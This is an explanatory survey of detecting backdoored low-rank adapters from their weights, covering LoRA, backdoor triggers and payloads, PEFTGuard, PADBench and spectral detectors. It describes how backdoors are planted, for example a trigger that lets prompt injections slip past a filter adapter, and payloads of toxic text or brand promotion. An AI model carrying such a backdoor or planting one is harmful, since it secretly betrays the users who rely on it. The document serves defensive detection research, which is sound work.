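# Detecting Backdoored Adapters from Their Weights Without Knowing the Trigger

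## Adapters, backdoors and what a screener can see

A low-rank adapter is a small file that changes how a large neural network behaves without changing the network's own weights. People train adapters to make a language model better at coding or to give an image model a particular style. They post them on public sites such as Hugging Face, where anyone can download one and load it on top of the matching base model. An adapter can also carry a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model behave normally until a secret trigger appears in the input, and then do what the adapter's maker wanted. Backdoor detection for adapters means trying to tell such files from harmless ones, usually with little more than the file and the base model.

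### How a low-rank adapter works

Most of the stored numbers in a language model sit in large matrices. Each matrix W takes a vector x, the model's internal representation of a token (a word or a piece of one), and turns it into another vector, Wx. Ordinary fine-tuning, which means further training on a new task, adjusts every entry of every matrix, so each new task produces a file as large as the original model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to freeze W and to learn only a change to it, in the form of a product of two thin matrices:

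h = Wx + ΔWx, where ΔW = BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank. A reduces the input to r numbers and B expands those to d numbers, so the adapter's contribution depends on the input only through those r numbers. Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so the adapter changes nothing at first. Hu and colleagues also multiply the update by a constant, α/r, to set its strength. The formulas below omit this constant because it scales the whole update evenly.

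An adapter is much smaller than the model it modifies. A 4096 by 4096 matrix, a common size in models with seven billion parameters, holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, A and B hold 16 × 4096 numbers each, or 131,072 in total, which is 1/128 as many. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the file for a new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by using rank 4 and adapting only some of the matrices. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, report that an adapter for the open model Llama-2-7B takes about 10 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for the model. Files that small are easy to upload, and a user can keep dozens and swap between them. A user can also add BA into W once and run the result at the original speed.

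An adapter doesn't have to modify every matrix. Each layer of a transformer, the design behind current language models, has an attention part, through which tokens exchange information, and a feed-forward part, or MLP, which processes each token separately. Attention uses four matrices, called projections. The query and key matrices together determine how much one token draws on another, the value matrix determines what it draws, and the output matrix determines how the result re-enters the main stream. The MLP in many recent models has three more matrices, called gate, up and down. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) adapted all seven matrices in each of 28 layers, so one adapter file contained 196 pairs of A and B.

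The choice matters for detection because a test that examines only attention updates would miss a backdoor in the MLP. Liu and colleagues found some evidence that a backdoor can be located there. They took a backdoored mathematics adapter, which made the model mention "Amazon" in 92.5% of its answers to questions about OpenAI, and removed one part at a time. Removing the MLP part lowered the rate to 35%, while the mathematics score held. Removing any single attention matrix left the rate at 75% or higher.

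### Backdoors, and why ordinary checks miss them

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced backdoors to neural-network research. Its street-sign classifier did well on the user's own test images but mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when the stop sign had a special sticker on it. The sticker is the trigger, and the misreading is the payload. Triggers in text can be much more abstract. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) used rare letter strings, a fixed sentence, a particular grammatical construction, and a biblical style of writing. *LoRAScan* (Obidov, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists other kinds from earlier work, including a topic, a stated year, and a set of several phrases that must all be present to activate the backdoor. Payloads range from a wrong label to toxic text or promotion of a brand.

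Two rates describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. Clean accuracy is performance on inputs without the trigger. An attacker wants both to be high. Clean accuracy matters because people are unlikely to download an adapter that does its job badly.

Lelle's experiment shows that a backdoor can have little effect on clean accuracy. The adapters were meant to turn Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open language model, into a filter that labels incoming prompts as benign or as prompt injections (attempts to smuggle instructions into another system). To 546 clean training examples Lelle added a few poisoned ones, which were real injections labelled "benign" that began with the trigger, a reference to an internet standard. Clean accuracy was 95.7% both with no poisoned examples and with 25, but the share of injections that the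 trigger got past the filter rose from 1.7% to 100%. Those figures come from single training runs. Lelle also did three runs at each count of poisoned examples between 15 and 24. Over that range attack success rose unevenly from 31% to 94%, while average clean accuracy varied between 94.5% and 96.8% with no visible trend.

Backdoored adapters for other tasks also score about as well as clean ones on ordinary inputs. Sun and colleagues trained 250 clean and 250 backdoored adapters to judge film reviews. Both groups averaged 97.0% clean accuracy, and the backdoored group had an attack success rate of 99.8%. On a question-answering task, their backdoored adapters scored slightly higher than the clean ones, 66.1% to 64.7%. When Liu and colleagues gave a coding adapter the "Amazon" backdoor, the payload rate rose from 0 to 85%, while the score on a programming benchmark fell only from 0.198 to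 0.194.

A user who tests an adapter on a held-out test set measures the performance that the attacker took care to preserve. Guessing triggers is also impractical, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion two-token sequences, and a trigger may be a whole sentence or a writing style.

Researchers generally call an adapter "backdoored" because of how they trained it, regardless of how it then behaves. Lelle's adapters trained on three, five or ten poisoned examples count as poisoned, although in the first round of single runs the trigger worked on them no more often than on the clean adapter. Sun and colleagues' PADBench, a public collection of 13,300 adapters, includes one backdoored group with an average attack success rate of 11.2%. They kept weak backdoors on purpose, arguing that even an occasional toxic answer does harm. That is defensible, but it means a detector's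 score can depend on whether it catches adapters that hardly ever misbehave.

### From poisoned data to shared adapters

Early detection methods require information that someone downloading an adapter doesn't have. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) searched for poisoned training examples, which requires access to the training set. They took a network's internal representations of all the training images under one label, found the direction along which these varied most, and removed the images that lay farthest along it. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures with 5,000 per label, 250 poisoned images were enough to install a backdoor, and the method could often remove all of them. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) searched for the trigger instead, an approach called trigger inversion. For each label, they computed the smallest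 change that would make the classifier assign that label to every image. If one label needed an abnormally small change, they had probably found a backdoor. This method requires a running model, correctly labelled samples, and a list of possible outputs, which doesn't exist for a model that writes free text.

Shared adapters raised the question again. The uploader keeps the training data, and there are many files to screen. Sun and colleagues put the number on Hugging Face at over 10,000 by January 2024, and Lelle wrote of hundreds of thousands in May 2026. But an adapter narrows the search because it is a separate file that contains only the suspect change. With a complete model of unknown origin, a defender faces billions of weights and does not know which ones someone tampered with.

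The screener is the person or platform that must decide about such a file. Lelle assumes that the screener has the adapter's weights, the base model, the task that the uploader claims for the adapter, freedom to run any input, and perhaps one trusted clean adapter for the same task, but not the training data, the trigger or any knowledge of the payload. Sun and colleagues assume access only to the adapter's weights, without even the task. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) does the same, for a platform that must assess many adapters before it runs any of them. *Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) adds that a screener does not know in advance which type of attack to expect, or at what rank or on what data the attacker trained, and therefore cannot pick the right specialised detector.

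In these accounts, the attacker controls the training data and procedure and can test the adapter as much as they like before posting it. The attacker cannot change the base model, and since its weights are public, a user can check them against a published fingerprint. Whether the attacker also knows which test the screener will run matters a great deal, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume the attacker does not know.

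### Three sources of evidence

A weight-based test computes numbers from A and B without running the model. Its main advantage is that it requires no guess about the trigger. It also takes little compute. One of Lelle's tests checks all 196 modules in less than a second on an ordinary processor.

To interpret these numbers, a screener needs reference adapters known to be clean, and sometimes others known to be backdoored. Without them, no one can tell whether an update is suspiciously large. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters for each base model before judging any unknown ones. Comparison with references can in principle be a method by itself (train a clean adapter for the same task, then look for differences), but most published work uses it to decide whether a weight statistic indicates a backdoor. If the reference adapters differ from the suspect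 in rank, base model or training recipe, the test may flag that difference as a backdoor.

A behavioural test loads the adapter into the base model, runs it on chosen inputs, and monitors either the answers or the activity inside the network. Obidov and colleagues, for instance, first run ordinary prompts and record how strongly the A matrices respond, then reject any later prompt that causes an abnormal spike. They classify individual prompts, so a user could keep using an adapter that remains under suspicion. Unlike a weight statistic, a behavioural test may observe the payload directly, but only if some input contains the trigger or comes close to it.

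Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues object to running models at all at the scale of a public platform, because it is slow and the trigger is unknown. The objection about speed depends on how many inputs one needs and will weaken as computing gets cheaper, but the objection about the trigger will not.

### Singular values, and why tests should use the product

Many weight-based tests work from the singular values of the update. A matrix stretches some input directions more than others, and the singular values measure by how much. Take a toy update with two rows:

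ΔW = [2 1; 1 2]

The input (1, 1) comes out as (3, 3), three times as long. The input (1, −1) comes out unchanged. The two inputs are at right angles, and so are the two outputs, and the factors 3 and 1 are the singular values. Any matrix permits a decomposition of this kind. One can always find perpendicular input directions v₁, v₂, … that the matrix carries to perpendicular output directions u₁, u₂, …, each with its own strength σ:

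ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

The singular values of a matrix, listed from largest to smallest, are its spectrum. A rank-16 update has at most 16 nonzero singular values. For example, the matrix [1 1; 1 1] has singular values 2 and 0, so its rank is one. It doubles the input (1, 1) and maps (1, −1) to zero.

A backdoor may leave a trace in the shape of an update's spectrum, meaning how its total strength is divided among directions. Spectra of 3 and 1 and of 2 and 2 have the same total, but the first has three quarters of it in one direction. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues reason that a backdoor ties one trigger to one response, a rule simple enough for a single strong direction to encode, so a poisoned update should look more concentrated than a clean one. This is plausible, but a clean adapter trained on a narrow habit might be concentrated too, and only experiments with many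 kinds of clean adapter can show how often that happens.

It might seem simpler to examine A and B directly, since those are what the file contains. The trouble is that they are not unique. Double every entry of B and halve every entry of A, and all the numbers in the file change while the product BA, and with it everything the model does, stays the same. Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on LoRAs*, state the general case: for any invertible r by r matrix R,

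(BR)(R⁻¹A) = BA

A test based only on the size of A would therefore depend on how the scale is split between A and B, which is arbitrary, and an attacker could set that size to any value without changing what the adapter does. The singular values of BA don't depend on this split.

Nor does a test have to multiply out all 16.8 million entries to get them. One writes B = Q₁R₁ and Aᵀ = Q₂R₂, where the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are perpendicular and of length one, so that multiplying by them stretches nothing. (This is the QR decomposition, a routine operation in any numerical library.) Then

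BA = Q₁(R₁R₂ᵀ)Q₂ᵀ

and the small matrix in the middle has the same nonzero singular values as the full update. At rank 16 it has 256 entries. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues and Pitzalis and colleagues both compute their spectra this way, which is a large part of why such tests are fast.

The singular values of ΔW give the strengths σ of the update but omit the directions u and v, which determine which inputs the update responds to and what it does with them. Putterman and colleagues point out that flipping the sign of one factor turns ΔW into −ΔW, which has the same singular values and may wreck the model. A test built on singular values can therefore show that an adapter is unusual. Attributing this to a backdoor requires a further inference, whose soundness depends on the reference adapters.

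### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most detectors give each adapter a score, with higher scores more suspicious, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the screener flags an adapter. Suppose four clean adapters score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and four backdoored ones score 0.4, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. With the threshold at 0.5, the test catches three of the four backdoored adapters, a true positive rate of 75%, and wrongly flags one of the four clean ones, a false positive rate of 25%. Accuracy, the share of all eight verdicts that are right, is also 75%. Raising the threshold to 0.65 removes the false positive and lifts accuracy to 87.5%. At 0.95 the test flags nothing, and accuracy falls to 50%.

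AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores rank adapters, without requiring a threshold. It is the chance that a random backdoored adapter scores higher than a random clean one. In the example, the backdoored adapter scores higher in 15 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.94. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means guessing. Below 0.5, clean adapters tend to score as more suspicious than backdoored ones.

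A detector can have a high AUROC but poor accuracy if its threshold is badly placed. Sun and colleagues trained one variant of their detector on three kinds of attack and tested it on a fourth, where it reached an AUROC of 0.972 but an accuracy of 68%. It ranked the adapters nearly correctly, but the threshold was wrong for the new attack. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues set their threshold using a separate batch of labelled adapters. If the clean and backdoored scores do not overlap, they place it a quarter of the way from the highest clean score to the lowest backdoored one. Pitzalis and colleagues set theirs using the true number of backdoored adapters in the test set. They are open about this and do it to evaluate the scores separately from calibration, but their accuracy figures therefore depend on a number that no screener would know.

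How often a detector's flags are correct also depends on the share of adapters that are backdoored. Test sets in this literature are often half clean and half backdoored, which is presumably not true of a public platform. If ten of 10,000 adapters are backdoored, a test that catches all ten with a false positive rate of 1% will also flag about 100 harmless ones. About ten in every eleven flags will then be false, even though the test classifies 99% of the adapters correctly. For bulk screening, the false positive rate is therefore the first figure to look for, and small test sets estimate it imprecisely. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues report no false positives among 50 clean test adapters for each base model. With no errors in 50, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is still nearly 6%, and that assumes the 50 resemble what people actually upload.

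## A classifier trained on raw adapter weights: PEFTGuard

PEFTGuard was the first detector designed specifically for adapters. Sun and colleagues posted it in 2024 and presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025. The name comes from parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT), the umbrella term for low-rank adapters and related methods. Sun and colleagues trained a neural network on the complete weight updates to distinguish backdoored adapters from clean ones, rather than choosing a statistic, such as the largest singular value, that a backdoor should raise. The network is almost perfectly accurate when it has already seen examples of the same attack. How well it detects other attacks is less clear, and much of the evidence on both sides comes from their own experiments.

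### From adapter file to verdict

Sun and colleagues first build a set of labelled adapters. They draw random subsets of a task's dataset, poison some, and train one adapter on each. The labels are reliable because they know which subsets they poisoned.

PEFTGuard then turns every adapter into an input of one fixed size. It can't use A and B directly because their shapes depend on the rank. Multiplying them gives a full-size update ΔW whatever the rank, and also removes the arbitrary split of scale between the two factors. PEFTGuard then stacks the query and value updates from all layers. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers with two 4096 × 4096 updates each, so the stack measures 64 × 4096 × 4096, a little over a billion numbers. A rank-256 adapter file stores the same information in 134 million numbers, one eighth as many.

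The last step is to train the classifier on these stacks. A convolutional layer slides small grids of learned weights over each stack to produce a smaller output, which fully connected layers then classify as clean or backdoored. The convolution is used mainly to shrink the input, since each unit in a fully connected first layer would need a billion weights.

Convolution is a slightly odd choice here because neighbouring entries in a weight matrix have no special relation, unlike neighbouring pixels in a photograph, which usually belong to the same object. But the base model is frozen, so a given position in a given layer's query update has the same role in every adapter for that model, and the classifier's later layers can use this consistency.

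The classifier's accuracy depends a good deal on how it shrinks its input. When Sun and colleagues replaced the convolution with average pooling, which replaces each patch of entries with its mean, accuracy on adapters for news classification fell from 98% to 50%. Max pooling, which keeps the largest entry of each patch, gave 89%. Positive and negative entries cancel in an average, so the signal presumably lies in individual entries or small patterns. Sun and colleagues leave identifying those patterns to future work.

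### The adapters in PADBench

The examples come from PADBench, the collection that Sun and colleagues released with the detector. PADBench divides its adapters into groups, some of which share the same clean adapters. With shared adapters counted once, it contains 5,900 clean and 7,400 backdoored adapters, or 13,300 in total. A typical group has 250 of each, with 80% used for training and validation and 20% for testing.

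Four of the attacks put a trigger into ordinary text:

- RIPPLES inserts a rare string such as "cf" or "mn".
- InsertSent inserts a fixed sentence, for instance one about watching a 3D film with friends.
- Syntactic rewrites the input to fit a single grammatical template, which opens with a subordinate clause.
- StyleBkd rewrites the input in a biblical style.

Sun and colleagues used all four on two tasks, judging film reviews and sorting news items into four categories, and also used InsertSent on question answering. The payload is a fixed answer: "positive" for a film review, "World" for a news item, and "idiot" for a question. Two more datasets, used to train adapters to follow general instructions, have toxic text as the payload. The trigger is the word "SolidGoldMagikarp" in the first and a sentence containing "Manchester United" in the second, which uses a more complex way of planting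 the backdoor. The poisoning rate is 5% throughout.

The base models include seven language models, from RoBERTa-base to Llama-2-13B, along with one image classifier and one model that answers questions about pictures. But the collection is less varied than its size suggests. Of the 13,300 adapters, 9,300 are for Llama-2-7B, and Sun and colleagues list 8,300 in groups that use the "Manchester United" dataset. Those groups differ in base model, rank, training method or choice of attention matrices, but they all have the same trigger and payload.

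Pitzalis and colleagues call PADBench the largest library of backdoored adapters and use it for their own detector, but they caution that it may not represent backdoors that occur in practice. They also note that results on query and value updates don't establish anything about adapters that target other matrices. There is some support for this second caution, because Liu and colleagues found much of their "Amazon" backdoor in the MLP, which no group in PADBench is listed as modifying.

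### Results on familiar attacks

For Llama-2-7B, Sun and colleagues trained and tested a separate classifier on each of eleven combinations of dataset and attack. Accuracy ranged from 98.3% to 100%, and the lowest AUROC was 0.984. For each of the other language models, accuracy was at least 98.3% and AUROC was 1.000. Classifiers for the image model and the picture-question model both exceeded 99% accuracy. Detection worked equally well whichever attention matrices the attacker adapted, provided that the same matrices were adapted in the classifier's training examples.

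Each figure is an average over three training runs, usually with a test set of 100 adapters, so an accuracy of 98.3% means five errors in 300 classifications. Half of the test adapters are clean, and about 50 clean adapters are too few to rule out a false positive rate of several percent.

The classifier doesn't need many examples. On the "Manchester United" dataset, it reached 97% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.995 with 100 training adapters, and 100% accuracy with 200. Sun and colleagues used another 40 adapters for validation, so their smallest set-up needed 140 labelled adapters. A platform could easily produce that many for a popular base model.

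Sun and colleagues compared PEFTGuard with four earlier detectors, all of which run the model. The test used RoBERTa-base adapters for film reviews, with the fixed-sentence trigger:

| Detector | What it does | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Miner | trains a text generator to produce possible triggers | 50% | 0.500 |
| AttenTD | inserts neutral candidate words and looks for abnormal attention | 50% | 0.606 |
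| PICCOLO | searches by optimisation for words that could belong to a trigger | 76% | 0.890 |
| MNTD | classifies the model's internal response to a set of tuned queries | 88% | 0.937 |
| PEFTGuard | classifies the adapter's weights | 98% | 1.000 |

The low scores of T-Miner and AttenTD are not very informative. As Sun and colleagues acknowledge, T-Miner was designed for an older type of network, and AttenTD tries single words, so it is poorly suited to finding a trigger that is a whole sentence. MNTD is the fairest comparison because it is also a classifier trained on example models. It was the only one of the four methods that Sun and colleagues could apply to adapters that follow instructions, since the others assume a fixed list of output labels. On those adapters MNTD scored 51%, no better than guessing, while PEFTGuard scored 100%. Reading the weights was therefore a real advance on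 these four methods for adapters that write free text.

It is less certain what the classifier detects. PADBench's weakest backdoors, which succeed only 11.2% of the time, are in adapters trained with AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the rank during training. Yet a classifier trained on AdaLoRA examples separated poisoned adapters from clean ones with 100% accuracy. It must therefore respond to some trace of the poisoned training data, whether or not training produced a usable backdoor. That may be an advantage, but an honest uploader's data could contain a small, unusual subset too, such as 5% of examples in a peculiar format. PADBench has no group of clean adapters trained on such data, so these results don't show whether PEFTGuard would flag them.

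### Other ranks and other training methods

In the results so far, the training and test adapters were made the same way. A screener will usually face adapters made differently. Sun and colleagues varied the rank, the training method and the attack.

Adapter rank had little effect on detection. A classifier trained only on rank-256 adapters scored between 96% and 100% on ranks from 8 to 2048, with an AUROC of at least 0.995 at every rank tested. Its weakest result was at rank 2048. The same classifier can be used across ranks because its input is the product BA, which has the same shape at every rank.

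The classifier also transferred from ordinary LoRA to three variants. QLoRA trains the adapter on top of a base model compressed to four bits per weight. LoRA+ uses a higher learning rate for B than for A, and DoRA treats the length and direction of the weights separately. Accuracy on all three was at least 99%, with an AUROC of 1.000. However, the trigger and payload were the same as in the classifier's training data, so these tests measure only how well it tolerates a change in how the adapters are trained.

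On AdaLoRA the same classifier had an accuracy of 50% and an AUROC of 0.000. An AUROC of zero means that every clean AdaLoRA adapter scored as more suspicious than every backdoored one, so the scores separate the two groups perfectly but in the wrong direction. With this reversed ranking and equal numbers of clean and backdoored adapters, accuracy can be 50% only if the threshold lies above all the scores or below all of them; a threshold between the two groups would have made every verdict wrong. The classifier therefore gave all the AdaLoRA adapters the same verdict.

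A screener who knew that the ranking was reversed could flip the classifier's verdicts. But discovering the reversal requires labelled AdaLoRA adapters, and a screener who has those can train on them directly.

Sun and colleagues suggest that AdaLoRA's changing rank produces a different pattern of backdoor. Low rank alone can't explain the failure, because the classifier did well on ordinary LoRA adapters with the same rank as the AdaLoRA ones, 8. Weak backdoors aren't a sufficient explanation either, since a missing signal should give an AUROC near 0.5. The failure also isn't limited to convolutional networks. Pitzalis and colleagues trained their detector, which uses summaries of singular values, on the other four methods, and its AUROC on AdaLoRA was 0.263, again well below chance. Some differences between clean and poisoned adapters apparently change sign with the training method, which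 a detector can't learn from adapters trained with only one method.

### Other attacks

To test transfer between attacks, Sun and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each of the four text attacks and tested it on the other three. All these adapters are for Llama-2-7B and sort news items. Each table cell gives accuracy followed by AUROC.

| Trained on | Fixed sentence (InsertSent) | Rare word (RIPPLES) | Grammar (Syntactic) | Biblical style (StyleBkd) |
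|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 98.3% / 0.996 | 54.3% / 0.851 | 54.3% / 0.892 | 64.3% / 0.965 |
| Rare word | 50.0% / 0.670 | 100% / 1.000 | 50.0% / 0.722 | 50.0% / 0.662 |
| Grammar | 61.3% / 0.845 | 56.7% / 0.828 | 99.3% / 0.998 | 95.3% / 0.986 |
| Biblical style | 50.0% / 0.718 | 50.0% / 0.795 | 50.0% / 0.849 | 100% / 1.000 |

Only one of the twelve transfers, from grammar to biblical style, gave usable verdicts. The reverse transfer failed, at 50%, although both attacks rewrite whole passages. Still, the AUROC was above 0.5 in all twelve cases and averaged 0.815, so the scores carried some information about attacks the classifier had never seen.

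AUROC can stay high while accuracy falls to 50% because the scores can shift relative to the threshold and still keep their order. If we divide the eight scores from the earlier example (0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 for clean adapters, 0.4, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 for backdoored ones) by ten, their order doesn't change, so the AUROC is still 0.94. But every score is now below the threshold of 0.5, so the test flags nothing and accuracy is 50%. Moving the threshold to 0.065 would raise accuracy to 87.5%.

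Training probably placed the boundary between clean adapters and those with one kind of trigger, for example biblical style. Adapters with a rare-word trigger may then lie slightly further from the clean ones than chance would put them, but still on the clean side. PADBench uses the same clean news adapters for all four attacks, and the classifier trained on biblical style made no mistakes on its own test set. If all four test sets contained the same clean adapters, the classifier also labeled those correctly in the other three, so its 50% accuracy there means it missed every backdoored adapter.

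A screener could try to fix this without a sample of the new attack by flagging any adapter that scores higher than, for example, 99% of clean adapters. Those clean adapters would have to resemble what people upload. Even then, an AUROC of 0.72 or 0.85 means that many backdoored adapters score in the same range as clean ones, so no threshold would separate the two groups well.

Sun and colleagues changed the training to use three attacks at once and added a contrastive loss, which trains the network to give adapters with the same label similar internal representations and adapters with different labels dissimilar ones. They then trained three such classifiers on the same data and averaged their parameters into one, a technique called model fusion. Accuracy on the attack left out of training rose to 95% for biblical style, 93% for the fixed sentence, 91% for grammar and 90% for the rare word,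 with AUROC between 0.922 and 0.993. Accuracy on the attacks included in training dropped somewhat and now ranged from 93% to 100%.

The contrastive loss, the fusion of classifiers, and the number of attacks in training all seem to matter. With the grammar attack held out of training, accuracy was 91% with three fused classifiers, 85% with two, and 68% without fusion. Without the contrastive loss, it was 74%. The number of attacks in training had the largest effect. With only two, accuracy was between 50% and 59% even with both techniques, although the AUROC was above 0.97 in two of the three cases. Adding a third attack therefore mostly improved the position of the threshold.

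These are good results, but "unknown attack" here means only that the form of the trigger was new. The base model, task, rank, poisoning rate and even the payload were the same in training and testing, and an attacker could change any of them. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) reports that PEFTGuard detected none of the adapters backdoored with that paper's attack.

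### A new classifier for each base model

PEFTGuard must be retrained for each new base model. The immediate reason is that the input size depends on the model's layer count and width. Llama-2-13B has 40 layers and a width of 5120, so its input would measure 80 × 5120 × 5120, which doesn't fit a classifier built for 64 × 4096 × 4096. Sun and colleagues report that a single classifier still performed well when they shrank the inputs from several models to a common size and trained it on them, but they give no figures and don't show whether it would work on a model absent from training.

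Even when their matrices have identical shapes, two base models from separate training runs don't assign the same roles to the same positions, so a pattern of entries that indicates a backdoor in one may be meaningless in the other. A classifier that reads raw entries depends on those positions, whereas reordering a matrix's rows or columns doesn't change its singular values.

Each base model therefore needs its own set of labelled adapters, about half of them deliberately backdoored. In a review printed with Sun and colleagues' published paper, the symposium's programme committee raised concerns about the work of building such a set and about transfer to newer training methods and attacks. Dogani, İşler and Laoutaris (2026) object more strongly in *IndexGuard* that language models change too fast for a labelled collection to be available in practice. Their own method is for federated training,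 in which many parties jointly train one adapter. It compares the parties' updates with each other and needs no labelled examples. For a public platform, the objection seems overstated, since 140 adapters were enough in one test. It is harder to know which attacks those adapters should contain.

Obidov and colleagues raise a different limitation, which is that PEFTGuard classifies the whole adapter without indicating which inputs set off the backdoor. Someone who receives a warning must discard the adapter or apply a separate defence, so a false positive can lead them to throw away a useful adapter. This applies to any test that classifies adapters from their weights, but it matters more here because users have little way to check a score computed from a billion entries.

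Later weight-based detectors mostly use inputs that are smaller and easier to interpret than PEFTGuard's. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues replace the billion numbers with 20 and report 100% accuracy on three families of base model, though they still train a separate detector for each. Pitzalis and colleagues keep more detail, summarising the singular values separately for each attention head (one of the parallel units that make up a layer's attention). Their detector's average AUROC on the twelve transfers between attacks was 0.872, compared with 0.815 for PEFTGuard.

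## Twenty spectral numbers per adapter

Sun and colleagues could not say which of the billion numbers in PEFTGuard's input reveal a backdoor. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues instead guess how a backdoor changes an update and measure only that. They compute five statistics for the update to each of the four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) in one layer, which makes twenty numbers per adapter. A logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, combines them into a score. The detector made no mistakes on their own benchmark, but that benchmark may be much easier than screening real uploads.

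### Five statistics for each matrix

Call the singular values of one update σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ, and let pᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + … + σᵣ) be each value's share of the total. The five statistics are:

- the largest singular value, σ₁
- the Frobenius norm, √(σ₁² + … + σᵣ²)
- the share of the largest value, p₁ = σ₁ / (σ₁ + … + σᵣ)
- the spectral entropy, H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pᵣ ln pᵣ)
- the kurtosis of the entries, K = mean of (w − m)⁴ / (mean of (w − m)²)², where w runs over all the entries of ΔW and m is their average

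The largest singular value and the Frobenius norm measure the size of the update. The Frobenius norm is also the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. The remaining statistics measure shape. Entropy is 0 when a single direction holds all the strength and reaches its maximum, ln r, when all r directions are equally strong. Kurtosis is about 3 when the entries follow a bell curve and much higher when a few entries are much larger than the rest. Doubling the whole update doubles both measures of size and leaves the shape statistics unchanged.

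Strictly, kurtosis isn't a spectral number, because two matrices with the same singular values can differ in it. The matrices [1 0; 0 0] and [0.5 −0.5; −0.5 0.5] both have singular values 1 and 0. The first has all its strength in one entry and a kurtosis of 2.33. In the second, all entries are equally large and the kurtosis is 1. (The detector of Pitzalis and colleagues also uses a kurtosis, but they compute it from the singular values, so it is a different quantity.)

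### Two spectra worked by hand

Two rank-4 updates can both have singular values that sum to 10, even if one has most of its strength in one direction and the other spreads its strength almost evenly across all four.

| | (8, 1, 0.5, 0.5) | (3, 2.5, 2.5, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 8 | 3 |
| Frobenius norm | 8.09 | 5.05 |
| Share of the largest value | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Spectral entropy | 0.71 | 1.38 |

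For the first spectrum the shares are 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, so the entropy is

H = 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.1 × 2.303 + 2 × 0.05 × 2.996 = 0.71

The second spectrum's entropy is close to ln 4 = 1.39, the maximum for four directions. Raising e to the entropy gives a rough count of the directions in use, about 2.0 for the first spectrum and 4.0 for the second.

Scaling the first update down to an eighth of its strength lowers its largest singular value to 1 and its norm to 1.01, well below those of the second update, but leaves the share at 0.8 and the entropy at 0.71. Honest uploaders choose very different learning rates and numbers of training steps, and both affect the size of an update. If backdoors do produce concentrated updates, concentration would therefore be a more useful warning sign than size.

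### Singular values from the small factors

The detector computes the singular values of BA with the QR shortcut described earlier, from the small matrix R₁R₂ᵀ in the middle of Q₁(R₁R₂ᵀ)Q₂ᵀ.

A small case shows the steps. Let B have the columns (3, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and let A have the rows (1, 0, 0) and (1, 2, 0). Their product is

BA = [3 0 0; 4 0 0; 1 2 0]

The columns of B are already perpendicular, with lengths 5 and 1, so R₁ = [5 0; 0 1]. The rows of A are not perpendicular. The second row consists of the first row plus twice the direction (0, 1, 0), which gives R₂ = [1 1; 0 2]. The middle matrix is therefore

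R₁R₂ᵀ = [5 0; 1 2]

Its singular values are 5.12 and 1.95, and those of the 3 by 3 product are 5.12, 1.95 and 0.

Q₂ᵀ discards the part of the input that A maps to zero and expresses the rest in r coordinates, without changing its length. The middle matrix does all the stretching, and Q₁ then maps the result into the full output space, again without changing its length.

For a rank-16 update to a 3072 by 3072 matrix, the size of the query matrix in Llama-3.2-3B, the two QR decompositions take about three million arithmetic operations, while finding the singular values of the multiplied-out matrix directly would take tens of billions. Kurtosis depends on individual entries, so the obvious way to compute it is to multiply out BA. At rank 16 that takes about 150 million multiplications, or well under a second on an ordinary computer.

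### From twenty numbers to a verdict

The twenty numbers have different scales, so the detector standardises each one: it subtracts the mean over the calibration adapters and divides by their standard deviation. A standardised value z of 2 then means two standard deviations above average. The score is

1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁z₁ + … + w₂₀z₂₀))

and always lies between 0 and 1. Fitting the regression means choosing the weights w and the constant b so that clean calibration adapters score close to 0 and poisoned ones close to 1.

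To finish the hand example, suppose the detector uses only the share and the entropy. In this invented case, the share averages 0.35 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the entropy averages 1.3 with a standard deviation of 0.15. The fitted weights are 1 for the share and −1 for the entropy, and the constant is −4. The concentrated spectrum has standardised values of 4.5 and −3.9, so the sum in the exponent is 4.5 + 3.9 − 4 = 4.4 and the score is 0.99. The even spectrum has standardised values of −0.5 and 0.5, which give a sum of −5 and a score of 0.01.

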